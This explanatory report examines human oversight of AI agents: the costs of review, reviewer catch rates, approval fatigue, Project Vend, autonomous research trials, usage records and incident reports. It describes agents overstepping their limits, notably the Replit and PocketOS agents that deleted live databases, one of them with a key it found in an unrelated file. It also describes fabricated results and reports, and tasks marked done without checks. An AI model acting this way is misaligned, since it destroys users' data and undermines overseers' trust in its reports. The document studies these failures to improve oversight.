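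At the higher target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. No policy could achieve a success rate above 90%, because the hypothetical reviewers were assumed to be wrong 10% of the time. A stricter definition of success also increased the need for review. About 22% of the runs contained a serious fault in how the agent had investigated the case, sometimes despite a correct verdict. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%.

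Scale AI sells data and evaluation services for AI, so it stands to gain if companies decide that ordinary benchmark scores aren't enough. Several of the same researchers also created the clinical benchmark. But they published results that complicate their argument, including the comparison of Qwen and MiniMax and the surprisingly good performance of the rule for indeterminate verdicts. A company could apply the procedure to its own cases without Scale AI, using reviewers whose success it has measured.

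### When review costs more than it saves

A company also has to decide whether review is worth paying for. Let q be the agent's error rate, L the average loss from an error, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches before they take effect, and r the cost of reviewing one case. If the agent runs unattended, errors cost qL per case on average. If someone reviews every case, the company pays r and still loses (1 − d)qL to the errors that the reviewer misses. Running unattended is cheaper when

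qL < r + (1 − d)qL

which simplifies to

dqL < r

The left-hand side is the loss that review prevents. Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, an average mistake costs $500, reviewers catch 60% of mistakes, and each review costs $4. (These figures are invented, as are the others for this agent.)

| Error rate | Loss prevented by review | Total cost per invoice with review | Total cost per invoice unattended |
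| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $6 | $8 | $10 |
| 1% | $3 | $6 | $5 |

Review is worth its cost at an error rate of 2% but not at 1%. The break-even point is r/(dL), or about 1.3%.

Whether review is worthwhile depends just as much on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. They would have to catch more than 40% of mistakes at an error rate of 2%, and more than 80% at 1%.

Poor reviewers can therefore make it look worthwhile to run even a bad agent unattended. If the agent gets 5% of invoices wrong and reviewers catch only a tenth of the mistakes, review costs $4 per invoice and prevents $2.50 of losses. Dropping it saves $1.50 per invoice, but the company then loses $25 per invoice to mistakes. It would do better to improve the review, or to have clerks pay the invoices if they can do it for less than $25 each.

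Reviewers also stop correct work. If they hold up 5% of the correct invoices and each delay costs $50, review costs the company another $2.45 per invoice and no longer saves money overall, even at an error rate of 2%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on permission rules that users write in advance, accounts for this problem by measuring both the share of unwanted actions that the rules block and the share of necessary actions that the agent completes. Rules that block everything would score perfectly on the first measure alone.

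The company can choose to review only some invoices. Suppose the agent's overall error rate is 1%, but the 30% of invoices on which it is least confident contain 60% of its mistakes. The error rate in that group is 2%, so review prevents $6 of losses per invoice and is worth $4. Among the other invoices, the error rate is about 0.6%, and review would prevent only $1.71 of losses per invoice. The company should therefore review only the first group, which is the kind of policy READY searches for.

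*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing supervision moves the work of checking elsewhere. Somebody still has to decide in advance what the agent may do, then validate its results and repair the damage afterwards. If those tasks add $1.50 per invoice, they exceed the $1 that the company saves by dropping review at an error rate of 1%.

The comparison also relies on an average loss, so a company that a single huge payment would ruin still needs a payment cap.

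### How many mistakes reviewers catch

People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong, which is called automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, brings together research on this and related problems. It explains why d may be lower than a company expects, but it gives no error rates for the experiments it cites, so it can't be used to estimate d.

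One reason is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A clinician who would reach the right verdict 90% of the time from the records alone may do worse after reading a wrong verdict from the agent. This is another reason to doubt the assumption in the READY study. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which even experts relied too much on AI, especially on work slightly outside their speciality.

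Reviewers may also get worse over time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. If this applies to agents, d may fall as an agent improves. When the agent's error rate drops from 2% to 1%, the people checking the invoices may see so few mistakes that they stop looking carefully.

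Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Adding a reviewer may still improve on the agent's results if the reviewer is better at the task. But a company can't assume that a reviewer will keep all of the agent's successes and remove most of its mistakes.

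In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which are faults that produce no error message. Participants ran tests and inspected the output rather than simply approving it, but not in a way that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Visible failures could make them look more closely, though the effect didn't always last.

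The reviewers' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied a great deal. A single value for d would hide that variation. A company also can't estimate d by asking reviewers how sure they are or by recording how much checking they do. Someone reviewing an invoice might confirm that every line adds up to the total and still approve a payment to a fraudster's bank account.

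*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, examined 17 software developers who use agents at work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same technology company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. Longer tasks might be harder to oversee. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not entirely independent.

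A company can measure d directly by planting known mistakes in the agent's work and counting how many its reviewers catch, as long as it stops the missed ones before they do harm. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and point to research on baggage screening, where test images of threats serve a similar purpose. If the invoice reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the company could be 95% confident that their true catch rate was between about 50% and 70%. That would be enough to justify review at an error rate of 2%, which requires a catch rate of 40%, but not at 1%, which requires 80%.

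The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, including the expensive ones. If reviewers catch wrong dates but miss wrong bank accounts, they may catch 60% of the mistakes but prevent far less than 60% of the losses. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could reuse the results to judge individual employees, who might then try to score well instead of reviewing carefully.

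### Approval fatigue and automated approval

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. The company says that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and some users turn the requests off.

The 93% doesn't by itself show that people are approving carelessly, because a careful user would also accept most requests if most of them were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and the user accepts 930. The 70 refusals could include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them, so d could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Telling careful approval from careless approval requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

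Anthropic tested an automated approver, an AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The approver missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The approver also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own employees, so it rarely interrupts routine work.

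These rates don't show whether software or people make better approvers. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so people had already caught some of them, and the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls the software approver a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise have no checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

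Automated approval is attractive mainly because it costs very little per action. Software that costs a few cents per action can be worth running even if it catches fewer mistakes than a person would. But an agent checked only by software is still running without human supervision, and the company bears the losses from any mistakes the software misses.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

A rule that requires people to approve every action may achieve little if they approve nearly everything. Anthropic argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that such a rule would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, because an agent that asks for permission less often is easier to sell. But *When Agents Act Unwatched*, which argues that less supervision has hidden costs, also warns that constant approval can lead to habituation,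 fatigue and superficial consent.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people stop paying attention, but they draw a different conclusion. In their view, developers have designed agents around the agent's needs and left users to do the oversight without suitable tools, so the remedy is to design the oversight properly. Their proposals include:

- asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's;
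- grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together;
- reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement;
- giving reviewers breaks, and regular practice at doing the task without AI;
- making sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions, and that following a long plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a web page. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but note that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. A further objection is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They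 reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' approval could make matters worse, since an agent might learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case that current oversight works badly than that the alternatives would work well. Some of the proposals are new, and others come from research on older kinds of automation. They also mention early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, so companies that sell agents may be reluctant to adopt them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, examined better ways to present an agent's finished work to the person checking it. It used a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which people stand in for software that doesn't exist yet. The researchers caution that a working version might make mistakes and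 would need a separate evaluation. All their participants worked for one large technology firm and had used agents before.

Mitchell and colleagues don't defend asking for approval of every action either, which narrows the disagreement. The cost comparison supports being selective. If a mistaken edit costs $1 to undo, a $4 review always costs more than it saves. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly deleting a database worth $100,000, a reviewer who catches only a fifth of such mistakes saves an average of $20 per review. Reviewers might also be more attentive to each request if they received fewer.

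An advantage of mandatory approval is that nobody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous. An action that looks harmless in a list of permissions may turn out to be dangerous. But this advantage depends on the reviewer noticing the danger, and Chatrath and colleagues cite research by Ben Green on how required oversight can give false assurance when reviewers are unable to do the checking. Anthropic says its automated approver should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

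Researchers could test much of this directly by giving the same agent to two groups of users, one approving every action and the other approving only actions that are hard to reverse. They could then plant the same mistakes in both groups' work and compare the losses from the mistakes that got through with the time each group spent on approvals.

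## Trials and usage records of agents at real work

In a benchmark, researchers prepare the tasks and can reset everything after a mistake. A few organisations have instead given an agent a whole job, such as running a shop, for days or weeks. These trials can expose mistakes that short tests miss, but each usually covers only one or two jobs. Other studies have examined records of everyday agent use, which can cover millions of actions but seldom show whether the work was right.

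### Project Vend

In spring 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial, which the company carried out with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices, ordered goods and answered customers on Slack.

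Andon Labs employees did the physical work of restocking the shop for an hourly fee, and they also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. But the agent could set prices, grant discounts and make promises to customers without anyone's approval, so that part of the job ran unattended.

The shop lost money. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost, then sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube.

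The agent repeated some of these mistakes after customers had pointed them out. After one employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. A benchmark such as τ-bench would miss this kind of repeated mistake because every task starts afresh.

The strangest failure began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after writing notes about an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security staff had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended. One such episode in a month is too little evidence to estimate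 reliably how often to expect another.

Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes much better results. The agent now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

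Anthropic had less success when it added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so each was likely to miss the other's mistakes.

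People still did much of the supervising, and Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". The agent had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. Employees also stepped in when its decisions went wrong. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper agent also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

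The later profits are therefore evidence about agents and people working together. They don't show how much the agent itself improved, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period. The job also became easier because the customers, who were Anthropic employees, had started to tire of pressing the agent for deals. Profit is also a poor measure of correctness, since a shop can make money while offering illegal wages.

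Andon Labs has since moved to running whole shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that agents now hire staff, manage supplies and pass government labour inspections with no human decision-maker. He also said of the original vending business that he doubted "humans can do much better". These claims come from someone whose company builds the systems. Testing them would require counting how often staff stepped in and comparing the shops with similar ones run by human managers.

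### Two research projects with real deadlines

A researcher may work for months before learning whether an idea was any good, while a shopkeeping agent gets a result from every sale. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could turn a research question into a finished paper. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles the data the model was meant for.

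Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and money for extra computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. On a scale of one to six, the persona paper scored two and the data paper scored one, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced the finished documents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The only technical problem that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that connected the model to its tools. The researchers also helped the agents by giving them an extra day, which is counted in the six days, and by asking them to rewrite their papers more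 clearly.

The papers failed because of poor judgement about the research. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on thin evidence, and wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

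The set-up included an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. In 15 rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

This suggests a simple oversight policy of sending work to a person whenever the AI reviewer rejects it, which would have caught both papers. But both were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and it is unknown whether this one would have passed a good paper.

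Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five cases. In one run, however, an agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in the project's files, which someone judging only the finished paper would not have seen.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the grading wasn't independent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and the logs for one project so that others can check their judgement.

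They also repeated the data project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in that company's own software. That agent had the opposite spending problem, using up the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same faults. Stronger models have appeared since.

Original research is also about as hard a job as an agent could be given. In an earlier experiment by the same group, an agent on a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app by itself. This contrast is a reason to ask which parts of a job need judgement that nobody can test automatically, because an agent may complete all the other parts and still produce something useless.

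### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI has published figures on the agents its researchers use for everyday work. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, and agents rarely do high-level planning.

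That division of labour doesn't show how often an agent finishes a task alone. Measuring that requires counting failed tasks as well as successful ones. In a hypothetical trial where agents succeed at 60% of their tasks but need help with half of those, they complete only 30% of all tasks alone. A buyer told that "half of successful tasks needed no intervention" could easily mistake this for a 50% chance of success without supervision.

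Figures that OpenAI released later avoid this problem by counting every task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these estimates of the share that agents completed without intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress for seven months, though agents still couldn't finish most of these tasks alone. Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. OpenAI might reasonably let an agent do the monitoring unsupervised but supervise its programming closely.

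A task can also count as free of intervention because nobody noticed that it needed any. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Nobody can watch four agents closely at the same time. OpenAI also warned, according to the article, that better models may have changed which tasks researchers give to agents, as well as how well the agents do them.

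### People choose which tasks to delegate

OpenAI's warning applies to almost every record of everyday use. People tend to give an agent the tasks they expect it to do well and do the others themselves. The recorded success rate therefore covers only the delegated tasks, which may be much easier than the rest of the job.

Suppose a programmer has 60 routine tasks and 40 difficult ones each month. With an old agent, she delegates only the routine tasks. A new agent is better at both, so she delegates everything. (These figures are invented.)

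| | Success on routine tasks | Success on difficult tasks | Recorded success rate | Success rate on all 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent, routine tasks only | 95% | 40% | 95% | 73% |
| New agent, all tasks | 97% | 60% | 82% | 82% |

The recorded rate falls from 95% to 82% even though the agent has improved at everything. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agent, if the programmer has a few bad experiences and stops delegating difficult tasks.

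A change in the mix of tasks could explain part of OpenAI's progress. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring, at 79%, and half were the programming it does worst, at 25%, its average would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the average would rise to about 66% even though the agent hadn't changed. OpenAI separates its figures by task length, which helps, but two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

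People also choose which tasks to supervise. If they watch an agent when they expect trouble and let it run alone otherwise, the unsupervised tasks will contain fewer mistakes, and someone comparing the two groups might wrongly conclude that supervision makes agents worse.

To learn how an agent would do on the whole job, a company has to stop letting employees choose which tasks the agent gets, at least for a while. It could draw tasks at random from everything that comes in, including those employees would rather keep, and have the agent attempt them while someone stands by to fix any damage. Project Vend came closer to this than most usage records do, because the agent had to handle whatever customers asked for.

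### How long people let Claude Code run

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, draws on two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email. These calls came through Anthropic's public programming interface, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents.

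Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays with different work.

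Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

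That explanation is reasonable, but the records also fit others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also differ from the typical new user. The figures on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on Claude Code after a bad experience never enter the group of experienced users.

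Not every interruption corrects a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed.

These figures measure how much people trust the agent. A 45-minute turn is the same length whether the agent finishes the program or spends the time on the wrong problem. Automatic approval is also ambiguous. People may turn it on because the agent has earned their trust, or because they accept 93% of permission requests anyway and are tired of clicking.

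### Who was involved in a million tool calls

In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the records. The staff checked Claude's accuracy on internal data where they could.

When Claude classified a tool call as having nobody involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. One cause was text that a person had written but the agent was only processing, such as a message it had to moderate. The 73% figure is therefore probably too high. However, customers may have people review an agent's work later, outside the records that Anthropic can see.

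Even if the 73% figure is correct, it does not mean that people supervised 73% of actions, because someone can be involved without approving, watching or checking anything. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

The 0.8% is a share of single actions, and a job may take many of them. At that rate, a job with 100 tool calls would include 0.8 irreversible actions on average. A customer service agent might look up records a dozen times and then send one email that it can't take back. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls per job, and nearly half of it came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change.

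Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real. Some of the riskiest groups of tool calls looked like attempts to steal data, but the company believes many were security tests. It also can't confirm whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. The 0.8% may therefore include simulated actions that could not have harmed anyone.

### Can agents handle more autonomy than people give them?

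Anthropic infers from these records that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped with each new model if the models' abilities had been the limit.

The steady growth suggests that something besides new models contributed. Users may have learned to trust the agent, attempted bigger projects or benefited from improvements to the product. But the growth doesn't show that the longer turns went well, because turns would also have grown steadily longer if users were gradually becoming careless.

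Anthropic's evidence from its own employees is better because it records whether tasks succeeded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. The success rate could also have doubled from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%, and only a rate near 90% would be much reason to stop supervising the agent. Anthropic also released new models during those months, which could explain the improvement even if the earlier models had no unused ability.

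Anthropic's study also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about half the time, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR counts human working time, and a fast agent could do a few hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes. At an 80% success rate, METR's estimate for the same model was only 27 minutes of human work.

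The inference may well be right about routine approvals, because if users accept nearly every request, many probably didn't need a person. But whether an agent can "handle" more autonomy depends on how many mistakes the user can accept, and the study sets no such limit. To support the claim that agents can handle more, Anthropic would need to give randomly chosen sessions more autonomy and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which sessions those were.

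A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Its size makes the averages more precise, but users still chose the tasks and how closely to watch the agent, so more data of this kind wouldn't settle whether an agent can run without supervision.

### How companies limit the agents they deploy

Anthropic can see what agents do through its programming interface, but little of the customers' systems around them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned the people who build those systems. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 valid survey responses, 86 of which were about agents in regular use or in a pilot with real users. The data come from April to November 2025.

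Most of these agents had little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that its developers had set in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always checks the patient's coverage, then the medical need and then the risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks on its results.

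Respondents called reliability their biggest challenge. Pan and colleagues found that teams still put agents into use, mainly by limiting what the agents can do. Some agents can read a company's systems but not change them. An agent that investigates outages may write a report for an engineer, who then decides what to fix. About half of the agents serve the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

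These agents therefore have limited autonomy, and their use in real companies is weak evidence that they would be reliable without the limits. Most of the teams interviewed couldn't have supplied better evidence, because 15 of the 20 had no fixed set of test cases with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. In the survey, 74% used human judgement to evaluate their agents. That figure includes checks during development as well as in daily use, and is not the share of the agents' work that people review.

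For some jobs, good evidence takes a long time to gather. A team may learn that its AI agent for insurance work made a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or money is missing, so a few months of records without complaints might include many undiscovered errors. Switching to a new model can also break an agent that used to work, and some teams keep an old model running for that reason.

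The percentages are rough, partly because respondents could skip questions. The 74% comes from only 31 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks or attended events on AI agents. Teams whose agents had failed and been withdrawn had no deployed system to report. Pan and colleagues describe their results as a picture of leading practice in a limited period and plan to audit deployed systems directly.

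### Work that ends without a check

Logs can show whether an agent tested its work before handing it back, which a survey can't. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions in which Khan, an engineer at Intel, used a coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes, and Khan and Kumar estimate that 23.4% of these ended without any check after the last change (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

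The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first set of rules put the share at 42.1% because it missed informal checks, such as loading the changed code to see whether it worked. Several revisions lowered the figure to 25.1%, and Khan then examined samples of the classifications by hand to correct for the remaining errors. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks, and much more often the agent ran the program it had changed.

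All the sessions came from one developer and one product, so the rate could be very different elsewhere. Khan and Kumar call the study a pilot. They are also proposing a system for recording such evidence, so they have a reason to find a need for one. Khan may have run some tests himself, outside the agent, that the log wouldn't include.

An unchecked episode isn't necessarily a failure, since a change such as correcting a spelling mistake in a comment leaves little to test. For anyone who wants to leave an agent alone, the bigger worry is that the software recorded that a check had run but not whether the code had passed. An episode in which every test failed would still count as checked.

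The agent also kept a to-do list, on which it marked 322 items as completed after changing files. For 186 of these (57.8%), the log contains no check between the change and the mark. A company that measured success by counting completed items would include all 186. Some of them were probably done correctly, but the log doesn't show which.

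## Incident reports and what they can prove

Unlike usage records, an incident report covers only one task, or a few, that went wrong badly enough for somebody to investigate.

A single confirmed failure refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If a vendor promises that its agent cannot delete a customer's live data, and the agent does so once, the promise was false for that set-up. A single failure is much weaker evidence against a claim that allows for some mistakes, such as the shop's promise of at most one costly error in 1,000 refund decisions. Testing that kind of claim requires knowing how many decisions the agent made, which is its exposure.

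Incident reports rarely include the exposure, and they cover only the failures that became public. Suppose agents carry out N runs, a share f of the runs fail, and a share s of the failures become public. The number of public incidents is then

R = N × f × s

Suppose 10 million runs have led to 20 publicly known deletions of live data (both figures are invented). The rate is one deletion in 500,000 runs if every deletion becomes public, but one in 5,000 if only one deletion in 100 does. Anyone can count the known deletions, and vendors may know the number of runs, but hardly anybody knows what share of deletions becomes public. When the number of known deletions rises from one year to the next, agents may be failing more often, people may be using them more, or more people may be looking for failures.

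Few failures are reported publicly, because some go unnoticed, such as a payment to the wrong bank account that nobody checks, and companies may keep quiet about those they do notice. Journalists then favour dramatic cases, so a deleted database is more likely to be covered than 1,000 slightly wrong invoices, even if the invoices cost more.

Each catalogue of incidents has its own criteria for what it includes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task's limits and some deception. It would leave out an agent that misread a refund policy 10,000 times by honest mistake. When OpenAI published six more cases in September 2026, it warned that they did not reflect how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It also admitted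 that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a web app with the AI agent of Replit, a software development platform. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, he had asked the agent for a front end to a database of business contacts. The agent could change the live database. Lemkin told it to freeze the code and assumed it would then change nothing without his permission.

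On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), he complained that it had also fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. The software engineer Vanlightly writes on his blog that Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got his data back.

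Lemkin blamed the product and asked how anyone could use it for real work if it ignored instructions. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* questioned his own part in the incident and pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback he had believed impossible. The Alicante post suggests that people who build software this way may overestimate what agents can do. Most of the public detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. But Replit's chief executive apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, so the deletion is hardly in doubt. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still delete the database.

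A second case, from April 2026, involved more safeguards. Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says he was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. By his account, the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It got access with a digital key it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

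Crane had relied on four limits. He thought work in staging couldn't affect the live system, the key could only manage web addresses, the agent would follow its written rules against destructive commands, and his backups would survive a deletion. But the key gave access to everything in his account at Railway, the company that hosted his data, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the database.

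PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters.

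Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. He writes that Railway's customers had no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make this choice obvious. He also confirms that a deletion ordered by software took effect at once, while one made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions ordered by software. One commenter in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's customer forum, blames Crane for leaving a powerful key in a random file.

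These explanations are compatible, because a narrower key, a delayed deletion or a separately stored backup would each have prevented most of the damage. Crane could have found the weaknesses beforehand by creating a dummy volume and checking whether the key could delete it, and whether its backup was still there afterwards.

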